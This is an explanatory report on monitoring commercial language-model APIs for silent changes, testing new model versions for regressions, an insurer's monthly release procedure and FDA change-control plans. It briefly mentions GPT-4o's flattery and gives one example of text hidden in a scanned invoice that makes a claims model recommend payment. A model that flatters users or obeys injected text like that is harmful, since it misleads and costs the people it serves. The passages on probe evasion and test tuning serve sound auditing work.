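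To find the undecided prompts, a tester sends many very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Rounding and small variations between runs make ties common enough to find, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt. The method requires access to the first token the model writes, so it fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, as Amazon did for two of the endpoints.

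The tester samples each prompt 50 times to establish a reference and then a few times at each check. With two equally likely tokens and three new samples, all three will be the same by chance a quarter of the time:

2 × (1/2)^3 = 0.25

An alarm triggered whenever one of the tokens went missing would be useless at that rate. With ten samples, the chance of one going missing falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues kept the number of samples low but used up to five prompts and averaged the shifts in how often each token appeared. In laboratory tests, this version ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

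They also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only shifts that lasted at least four days. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. One confirmed case in eight is limited evidence about the method's accuracy in practice, but it is more than the 2025 study had.

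Both methods compare a model with its own past. They can't help a customer who starts monitoring after the change, or who suspects that the provider never served the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the API with a trusted copy of the model that the tester runs locally, so the test only works for models with published weights.

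For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester collects one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy, and scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy. The tester then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by score. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 API answers in each tenth of the ranking. If the API's answers cluster at one end, the models probably differ.

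Zhu and colleagues set the test to give false alarms 5% of the time. In their trials, it very reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. It was much less reliable at detecting quantized models, whose weights the provider stores with fewer digits. It often caught 4-bit versions if they answered most requests. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would if nothing had changed.

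With commercial providers, the test raised an alarm in 96% of trials for a small Llama model from Nebius and in 99% for the same model from Novita. An older test that compares text character by character raised an alarm in every trial for a Mistral model from Hugging Face, but the only major difference was a missing space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the alarm rate fell to 21%. The missing space could have broken a customer's program, so whether the alarm was false depends on what the customer wanted to detect.

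### Allowing for honest differences in settings

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) aims to catch providers that secretly send a share of requests to a cheaper model. But a host can also serve the right model with unfamiliar settings, such as a different default temperature, a penalty on repeated words or an added system prompt. The paper therefore tests the broader hypothesis that the answers come from the advertised model under some legitimate combination of settings.

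Like Zhu and colleagues, they need the advertised model's weights. They calculate how surprising each answer is to that model and compare it with the surprise they would expect:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer with an expected surprise of 40, a standard deviation of 5 and an actual surprise of 58 has a z of 3.6. Unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still have a z above 3.

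Mei and colleagues limit how many answers can have a high z-score before an endpoint fails. To set the limit, they run the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and use the highest limit needed for any of them. In one set-up, an endpoint failed if more than 7 of 200 answers had a z-score above 3.

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of the 26 endpoints they had classed as honest. But when they left out settings that penalise repetition, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in up to 27% of audits.

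When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a local AI chip. Mei and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test, recalibrated to accept the same range of settings. It caught none of the 10% substitutions in the set-ups where they tried it.

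The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for a customer worried about version changes, because an update replaces one release with the next. Mei and colleagues also did not report results for a complete replacement, and the temperature adjustment might hide part of a shift that affects every answer.

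Tolerating different settings can also be a disadvantage. If a host starts penalising repeated words, a program that expects the same phrase in every answer may break. Mei and colleagues would rightly call that host honest, but the customer would still want to know about the change.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them, and earlier measurements | $0.14 a year, hourly | Most endpoints don't return them |
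| Undecided prompts | Text only, and earlier measurements | $2.20 a year, hourly | Needs the model's first word |
| Rank test | The model's weights | 100 API requests per audit, plus local computing | Misses 8-bit versions |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus local computing | Can miss the previous release |

The developer with the audio clips could not have used either of the last two, because Google does not publish the weights of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two would have required measurements from before July. Collecting a reference sample on the day a product launches costs a few cents, and a customer can't do it later.

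### False alarms from daily testing

A 5% false alarm rate is far too high for a test that runs every day, though it seems low for a single audit. A daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 79% (1 − 0.95^30).

Whether an alarm deserves attention also depends on how often models really change. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Suppose that is the true rate and the test catches every change:

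| Alarm rule | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 18 | 5% |
| One test at 1% | 3.7 | 19% |
| Two tests at 5% on consecutive days | 0.9 | 49% |
| One test at 0.1% | 0.4 | 70% |

Under the first rule, staff would investigate about 21 false alarms for every real change. They would probably stop checking alarms after a few weeks, much as JPMorgan's CIO got used to breaching its risk limits.

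Waiting for a second alarm helps because a real change is usually still there the next day. The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, but they may not be. If both compare new answers with the same small and unrepresentative reference sample, they are likely to be wrong in the same way. Using a large reference sample or collecting a second sample at the start reduces this problem.

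A stricter rule will miss more of the small changes, and some waiting rules delay the alarm by days. Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict rule. Their 189 endpoints produced roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a 5% test would have given about 19,000 false alarms. They counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They may therefore have missed some real changes, in which case their figure of 0.86 changes a year is too low.

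A customer that depends on one model can be less strict. For example, it could run a small daily test at the 1% significance level and follow each alarm with a larger test on fresh samples. False alarms would lead to about four of these larger tests a year.

### Harmless alarms, harmful silences and contract terms

An alarm shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues saw the text of the returned tokens change at one endpoint while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider splits text into tokens. The customer has to rerun its own quality tests to find out whether the product got worse.

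A more worrying problem is that these tests can miss harmful changes. A new filter that blocks questions about overdoses would do damage at a poison helpline, but a test that sends only the letter "x" might never trigger it. A fault that affects few requests is also easy to miss. When Anthropic's router was misdirecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a daily check of 24 requests would have had only an 18% chance of including a misdirected one. These tests work best for detecting changes that affect every request, such as new weights or system prompt edits like those at xAI.

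A dishonest provider could also recognise the tests and send them to the original model while other requests go to a cheaper one. Requests for one token in reply to "x" are easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using prompts from real conversations, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

Customers may not be allowed to run or publish such tests. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid it, although Cohere was one of the two best-scoring providers for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI more broadly prohibit using their services to compete with them, which a provider could apply to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, also prohibits benchmarking.

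The figure of six probably overstates the risk for an ordinary customer. An insurer that checks whether its claims model has changed isn't building a competing model. The risk is greater for rival developers and outside testers who publish comparisons. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

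Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a company that monitors its own supplier. Such a company would do better to get written permission in its contract to test the model and share the results with its auditors and regulators.

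### Three triggers for disclosure

Outside tests would matter less if providers had to disclose changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing vague words such as "material" in current rules with three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger would require the provider to evaluate the model again if an update moved benchmark results by more than a set amount, significantly changed which requests the model refuses, or gave it a new dangerous capability. A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differed too much from its earlier answers. A component trigger would require the provider to log, within a fixed period, any change to components such as the system prompt, safety classifiers, router or tools, even if no test detected an effect.

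The component trigger would have covered the instruction that made Claude Code write less in April 2026, which Anthropic believed to be harmless. The trigger would be less useful for accidental faults, since a provider can't log a change it doesn't know it has made. The drift trigger might detect those if the provider ran the prompts through the system that serves customers. It might also have detected GPT-4o's flattery, but only if the prompts included something like a bad business plan.

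Providers would object to the cost, and a log of every edit could become too long for anyone to read. Customers could use software to filter a log in a standard format, but only two of the nine providers now publish a changelog that software can easily read. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so regulators would still have to decide how much drift to allow.

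Providers may also tune their models to the reference tests. A provider that knows the fixed prompts can adjust an update until the model's answers to those prompts barely change, even if its answers to other questions change a great deal. The provider may not intend to deceive anyone. If it has ten candidate versions and one of them avoids a costly re-evaluation, it has a reason to choose that one.

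Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, and accept that neither would solve the problem completely. Changing the prompts changes the measure, so testers would have to run the old and new sets on the same version of the model before comparing results over time. Secret prompts don't stay secret for long, because the provider receives each one when a tester sends it through the API. The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on whether someone changed a part, not on a test score. But it relies on the provider to report the change, and outsiders often couldn't tell if the provider failed to do so.

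## Testing each new version when updates are frequent

A deployer that knows about a new version still has to decide whether to adopt it. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a version with a better average usually fails on some cases that the old one handled correctly. With monthly updates, these regressions can accumulate, and so can testers' mistakes from running many tests.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4 on prime numbers

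In the best-known early experiment, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 the same tasks. In the first version of the study, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

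The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test on which the right answer is always "yes" can't show whether a model can identify primes or just tends to answer "yes". They added 500 composite numbers, which are not prime, and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. In their view, neither version could do the task, and the update had only changed how the model guessed.

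Chen and colleagues later published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, on which accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would get about the June score. The March version probably scored higher because it could recognise easy composites, though not hard ones. The revised test included numbers such as 16,450, which is obviously even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30.

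Most of the fall came from a change in how the model answered. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version replied with about four. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the gap between the versions shrank from 33 percentage points to 9.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, and thought only the behaviour had changed. They accepted that a change in either can look the same to users, because either can break a product built around one way of prompting. A deployer therefore has to test a new version with its own prompts and software, on cases that cover every possible answer.

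### Regressions behind a better average

Researchers studied regressions before chatbots became popular. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, defined a "negative flip" as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language tasks after even very small changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them more common when the new model was only slightly better overall, which matters for anyone who adopts small updates often.

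Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on recognising toxic comments, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. In 87.9% of the cases where it rose, at least one previously correct answer became wrong. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt but raised it with a prompt that contained two worked examples. A deployer that changes models may therefore need a new prompt too, and has to restore the old prompt if it returns to the old model.

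In a set of GitHub discussions, most of the new errors were missed abuse. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the regressions.

Regressions do additional harm when people have learned where a model is reliable. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired online workers to judge whether objects were defective with advice from an AI assistant. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and doing the work without the advice earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average:

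0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

Workers could make money only by learning which objects the assistant got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better than before if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose assistant had never improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

More recent studies ask each question many times to separate real changes from the normal variation in a model's answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested two pairs of small open-weight models on 2,000 questions, ten times each. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each, and counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points.

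| Update | Type of question | Change in average, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Four academic subjects | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Four academic subjects | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
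| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, since questions that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. These percentages are therefore not estimates for ordinary work. In Cacioli's check, the number of questions on which Qwen did worse was within the range that chance could produce. But the OpenAI results are hard to explain by chance, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, their method found practically no reliable changes.

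The result in the last row of the table also depends on how strict the scoring is. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.9 points when the scorer required the exact format, but only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in formatting. The decline therefore matters mainly to deployers whose software depends on the exact format.

It is difficult to predict which cases an update will break. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of regressions occurred on cases where the model gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions, so checking only the cases where its answers vary would miss most of them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared several warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, and found that the best one depended on the task and the update. They also showed that a system could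 send risky cases back to the old model, but this works only while the old model is available. Most of their signals also require access to a model's internals.

### A paired comparison on 2,000 cases

Suppose an insurer rents a model to sort claims by urgency. The insurer keeps 2,000 past claims that experienced staff have sorted by hand, and runs the old and new versions of the model on all of them.

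| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 |

The old version gets 1,800 claims right and the new one 1,820, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. To judge whether the improvement could be luck, the insurer needs only the 140 claims on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of those claims would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

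z = (80 − 60) / √(80 + 60) = 20 / 11.8 = 1.7

This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The calculation is McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same test with a small correction, which would lower the result here to 1.6. If the insurer had tested the versions on two different sets of 2,000 claims, the same accuracies would have given a z of only about 1.1, because one set might have been easier than the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason and calls the extra precision "free".

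The insurer need not reject the update just because the result is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.2 to +2.2 percentage points, so the update passes if the insurer allows a new version to be at most one point less accurate.

The 60 regressions still need attention. They are 3% of the test claims, so an insurer that handles 100,000 claims a month could expect about 3,000 new errors a month, along with about 4,000 corrections. The people affected by the new errors gain nothing from the corrections. The new errors may also be more serious than the ones corrected. If 20 of the 60 are urgent claims that the new version classifies as routine, families with uninhabitable homes could wait weeks for help, and 80 corrections to routine claims would hardly make up for that.

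Someone should read all 60, which takes a few hours, and look for anything they have in common. Perhaps half involve handwritten forms, or the new version writes "high priority" where the insurer's software requires "urgent". An average would have hidden both problems, which may be easy to fix before release.

The insurer should rerun all 140 disagreements several times before reading them. In Xu and Wu's data, a single run of each version produced 175 apparent regressions, of which only 87 were reliable. The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. Rerunning only the 60 bad results would make the new version look better than it is, because it would remove the bad results that were due to chance but keep every lucky gain.

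The insurer also has to keep the scoring constant, so if it uses an automated grader, it has to score both versions with the same version of that grader. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well successive models judged whether a text answered a search query. On one set of queries, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with human judges from 56% to 36% with one prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% with another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes and found that all of them altered how severely models marked essays, in directions that varied even within one provider's models.

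A grader that stays the same can still be inaccurate. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They checked their automated graders against a sample of answers marked by three people. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers, but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a real improvement of 10 percentage points would raise the reported score by only about 5. Verint allowed for this in its comparison. An organisation can do so only if people have marked some of the answers.

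### Twelve updates in a year

A rule that works for one update can fail when an organisation applies it every month. If the insurer accepts any version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall from 90% to 78% over twelve updates that all satisfy the rule.

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each version. Each trade looked reasonable, but twelve approved updates in a row would lower both measures by 7.5 points. A policy that compared each version only with its predecessor regularly allowed this decline.

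Comparing only with the original version has the opposite weakness. If accuracy has climbed from 90% to 96%, a bad update could return it to 90% and still pass. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. A simpler rule for the insurer is that a new version may be at most one point worse than the last version and at most one point worse than a baseline, which stays fixed until a version is clearly better, then moves up.

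Comparing each version with a fixed baseline also helps detect gradual losses. With 2,000 claims and as many disagreements as in the example, a test at the 5% level would detect a true one-point loss only about half the time. The insurer would need about 4,300 claims to detect it 80% of the time. Several small losses could therefore go undetected in the monthly comparisons. A comparison with the fixed baseline measures their combined effect, and a total loss of three points is easy to detect even with 2,000 claims.

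False alarms accumulate too. Suppose the insurer tests each new version on twenty measures, such as accuracy on car claims, accuracy on Spanish-language claims and response time. If no version is actually worse and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a year of updates produces:

20 measures × 12 updates × 0.05 = 12 false alarms

If the measures are independent, only 36% of harmless updates would pass all twenty tests (0.95^20).

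The standard correction is to make each test stricter. At 0.25% per measure instead of 5%, the insurer would expect a false alarm less than once a year, but a loss would have to be about 70% larger to trigger a test. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows this drop in sensitivity and proposes sequential tests, which let staff check the results as often as they like without raising the overall false alarm rate. A practical compromise is to let only two or three important measures block a release, and to run a second test on fresh claims if any other measure gives a bad result.

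If the insurer uses the same 2,000 claims every month, staff will adjust the prompt until it does well on those claims, and some of the improvement won't carry over to new ones. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) gives statistical methods for approving a series of changes on the same data. The insurer can also keep some claims hidden from the prompt writers and add recent claims every month. *RADE* (2026) likewise recommends testing each update on both a permanent set, so that versions can be compared over time, and a fresh one, to check that the test still resembles current work.

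Rare errors are the hardest to rule out. Suppose the new version sorts 3,000 urgent claims without calling any of them routine. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be about 5%:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

The test therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 0.1%, or one urgent claim in a thousand. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the insurer would need about 300,000 urgent claims without an error. Running the same 60 claims 50 times each doesn't count as 3,000 trials, because this provides little information about other kinds of claim. Testing beforehand can't rule out such rare errors, so the insurer needs to release new versions gradually and be ready to reverse them.

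### A monthly release procedure for the insurer

The insurer handles 100,000 claims a month. Its provider releases a new snapshot of the model every month, and because the insurer uses a snapshot, it can keep the old version while it tests the new one. The most serious error is to treat an urgent claim as routine.

Staff begin by sorting each proposed change according to what it could affect:

| Change | Route |
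|---|---|
| Text or layout that the model never receives | Ordinary software checks |
| Edit to the prompt or settings | Stored claims, then approval by a second person |
| New snapshot, or a cheaper version of the same model | Full procedure |
| New grader, or a change to a limit | Full procedure, with fresh human labels and separate approval |
| Fix for a serious fault that is causing harm | Urgent route |

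The size of an edit is a poor guide to its risk. An instruction to write less made Claude Code perform worse, so the insurer tests its system on stored claims even after changing one line of a prompt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for rerunning a fixed set of tests after major updates to the documents a model retrieves. Versions made cheaper to run also need full testing. In a small pilot, *Alteron* (2026) found the most regressions after distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and only one after quantization.

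A grader must not change in the same month as the model it grades, and a new grader may require recalibrated limits.

For a new snapshot, the procedure takes 19 days:

| Days | Step | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Both versions sort the stored and fresh claims, and staff inspect the regressions | The new version may be more than one point worse than the last version or the baseline, or it misses a group of urgent claims |
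| 4–10 | Parallel run on live claims, with only the old version's answers in use | Staff can't explain a common type of disagreement |
| 11 | Independent approval | A serious defect is still open |
| 12–14 | New version sorts 5% of claims | It calls an urgent claim routine, or staff correct it noticeably more often than the old version |
| 15–18 | New version sorts 25% of claims | Same as for 5% |
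| 19 | New version sorts all claims, and the old one stays available | Same, with immediate rollback |

About 23,000 claims arrive during the parallel run. If the versions disagree on 7% of them, reading all 1,600 or so disagreements at three minutes each would take about 80 hours. Staff can instead read every disagreement in which one version called the claim urgent, plus a random 200 of the others. They should also read some claims on which the versions agree, since both may be wrong. Running two models for a week costs more, but customers won't notice if the new version fails.

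The approver works outside the team that wants the update and can refuse it. They see the regressions and unresolved problems along with the average result, and approve a specific combination of snapshot, prompt, settings and software. If they allow a minor defect to remain, they set a deadline for fixing it, and the approval lapses if the defect is still there after the deadline.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose similar gates, with separate thresholds for each type of risk. Their example requires every output to follow the correct format, which is too strict for most uses. A model that gets the format right 99.95% of the time would pass a test of 2,000 outputs only 37% of the time, and asking it again after a badly formatted answer usually takes little extra work. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that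 nobody yet has a principled way to set them.

The 5% stage covers only about 500 claims. If one claim in a thousand goes seriously wrong, the chance of seeing at least one such error at that stage is 39%. The 25% stage covers about 3,300 claims and raises the chance to 96%, assuming staff recognise the error when it happens. The first stage is therefore mainly a check for gross failures, such as answers that the claims software can't read.

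Staff agree on the stop conditions before the first live claim, because by the time a problem appears, the team will have spent two weeks on the update and may be inclined to explain the problem away. Any employee on duty can pause the release without asking permission, but only the approver can restart it.

Rollback restores the old snapshot with its prompt and settings. Staff practise it regularly, because an untested rollback may fail when they need it. The insurer also has to re-sort the claims that the faulty version handled.

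The log makes that possible because it records which version sorted each claim, when each change took effect, who approved it, and which tests and known regressions the approver saw. It also helps managers interpret the monthly figures. If the share of urgent claims falls from 6% to 4%, they can see whether a new version arrived that week.

A small company can't do all of this for every release, but it doesn't have to adopt every release. It could test the provider's new snapshots automatically each month and run the full procedure once a quarter. Each update it adopts would then be larger and might bring more regressions at once, but staff would have time to inspect them properly.

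### Urgent fixes and retired versions

Careful testing can also harm customers by delaying improvements. If the new version really is one percentage point more accurate, it would prevent a net 1,000 errors a month, so waiting 18 days for the full release would expose the insurer's customers to up to about 600 avoidable errors. The delay is more serious if the update fixes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

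Stopping the system during every test would be worse for many uses. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, with no exceptions for Tier 1 and Tier 2 agents. If revalidation took a week and updates came monthly, the agent would be offline nearly a quarter of the time. Suspension makes sense if an alias has already moved to an untested model that can do serious harm. A deployer on a snapshot can usually keep running the approved version during testing.

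That doesn't help if the approved version itself has the security flaw. Suppose someone discovers that text hidden in a scanned invoice can make the insurer's model recommend immediate payment. Staff should first limit the damage, for instance by sending every claim with an invoice to a person, which may take minutes and requires no new model. They can then spend about an hour testing the fix on the stored claims, get approval from a second person, and release it to everyone the same day. They must complete the parallel run and the remaining checks within a week, or the emergency approval expires.

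The urgent route needs a narrow definition, or people will use it for late projects. It should cover faults that are harming people or that attackers could exploit, and exclude missed deadlines and breached limits like JPMorgan's. The insurer should also count how many updates take this route. If half of a year's updates do, either the ordinary procedure is too slow or people are avoiding it.

Eventually the provider will retire the old snapshot, and the insurer will no longer be able to roll back to it or delay the update. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to public software on GitHub that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help a great deal. The share of late replacements was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for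 OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice.

Public projects are a rough guide to what an insurer would do. Some projects were probably no longer in use, and of the genuine late replacements that people checked by hand, only 40% repaired a working product. But some of the failures could happen anywhere. In one app for identifying dog breeds, the error handling returned "Golden Retriever" for every failed request. Kim also found that only 4.5% of the changes mentioned any evaluation or regression tests, so most developers seem to have replaced the model without measuring what else changed.

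With 60 days' notice, the insurer can run its 19-day procedure about three times if it starts at once. Finding a suitable replacement may take much of that time. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model version the first time, but only a couple of weeks once it had a standard set of tests. When Verint replaced its model, it used the old one as the baseline and rejected candidates that couldn't produce the required format, answered too slowly or were not clearly more accurate. It chose two replacements because neither met every need.

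Before the shutdown, the insurer should run the old version several times on all its stored claims and as many recent ones as it can. It can use the saved answers as a baseline after the model is gone, but not to find out how the model would have handled new kinds of claim. For rollback, the insurer needs another tested model, ideally from a different provider, or enough staff to sort the urgent claims by hand.

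If no replacement passes in time, the insurer should not lower its standard just to meet the deadline. It can use the best candidate for the claims that model handles well, have people handle the rest, and set a date for the next review. This will be slow and expensive, so the insurer should plan for it when it first decides to rely on a rented model.

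## Change plans approved in advance for medical devices and under EU law

A deployer can set its own release procedure, but some products also need a regulator's permission before they go on sale. If every later change needed permission too, makers would update rarely or spend much of their time on applications. To avoid this, the regulator can approve a range of future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The maker can then release any change that stays within the range and passes its tests.

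In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves change plans in advance for medical devices, including software for reading scans or monitoring patients. It calls these predetermined change control plans. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems but gives much less detail about what a plan should contain.

### The law and the current guidance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In April 2019 the FDA suggested that makers could describe such changes in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission.

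The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and issued the current version (2025) the following August. The three parts of a plan stayed the same. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the August text has worked examples and a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission, as the December text did.

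The guidance is only advice, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can break the law. The FDA may treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

The policy is also spreading. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, still a draft in May 2026, proposes similar plans for devices in general. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans.

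### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing unstable patients more often.

| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | Example for the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen | Retraining on more data to reduce false alarms |
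| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release steps | Significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | The risk that a quieter monitor misses some patients |

Sensitivity here is the share of unstable patients that the software detects.

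The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data, supporting another type of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients on whom the maker previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use. In one scenario, a retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission before offering this improvement, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

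The protocol must keep test data separate from training data, and the test data should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. If a version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the result and not release the version.

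A plan can cover software that updates itself or that adapts differently to each hospital. The FDA advises makers to set boundaries for automatic changes and to explain which local conditions would justify a local change.

Users should be told about updates made under a plan. The FDA recommends that the device's labelling mention the plan, describe the changes made so far and give the current performance. It also suggests that makers consider letting users read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, choices that few chatbot users get.

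### Fibresolve from version 1 to version 2

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. When a scan is inconclusive, doctors may have to remove lung tissue surgically, which can be dangerous. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, along with a change plan.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another image model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

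Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the test of the update. IMVARIA is among their affiliations. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients from the original study, of whom 83 had IPF:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | Above 30% |
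| Other patients correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | Above 80% |

The protocol also required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of IPF patients identified ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so version 2 passed comfortably on that measure.

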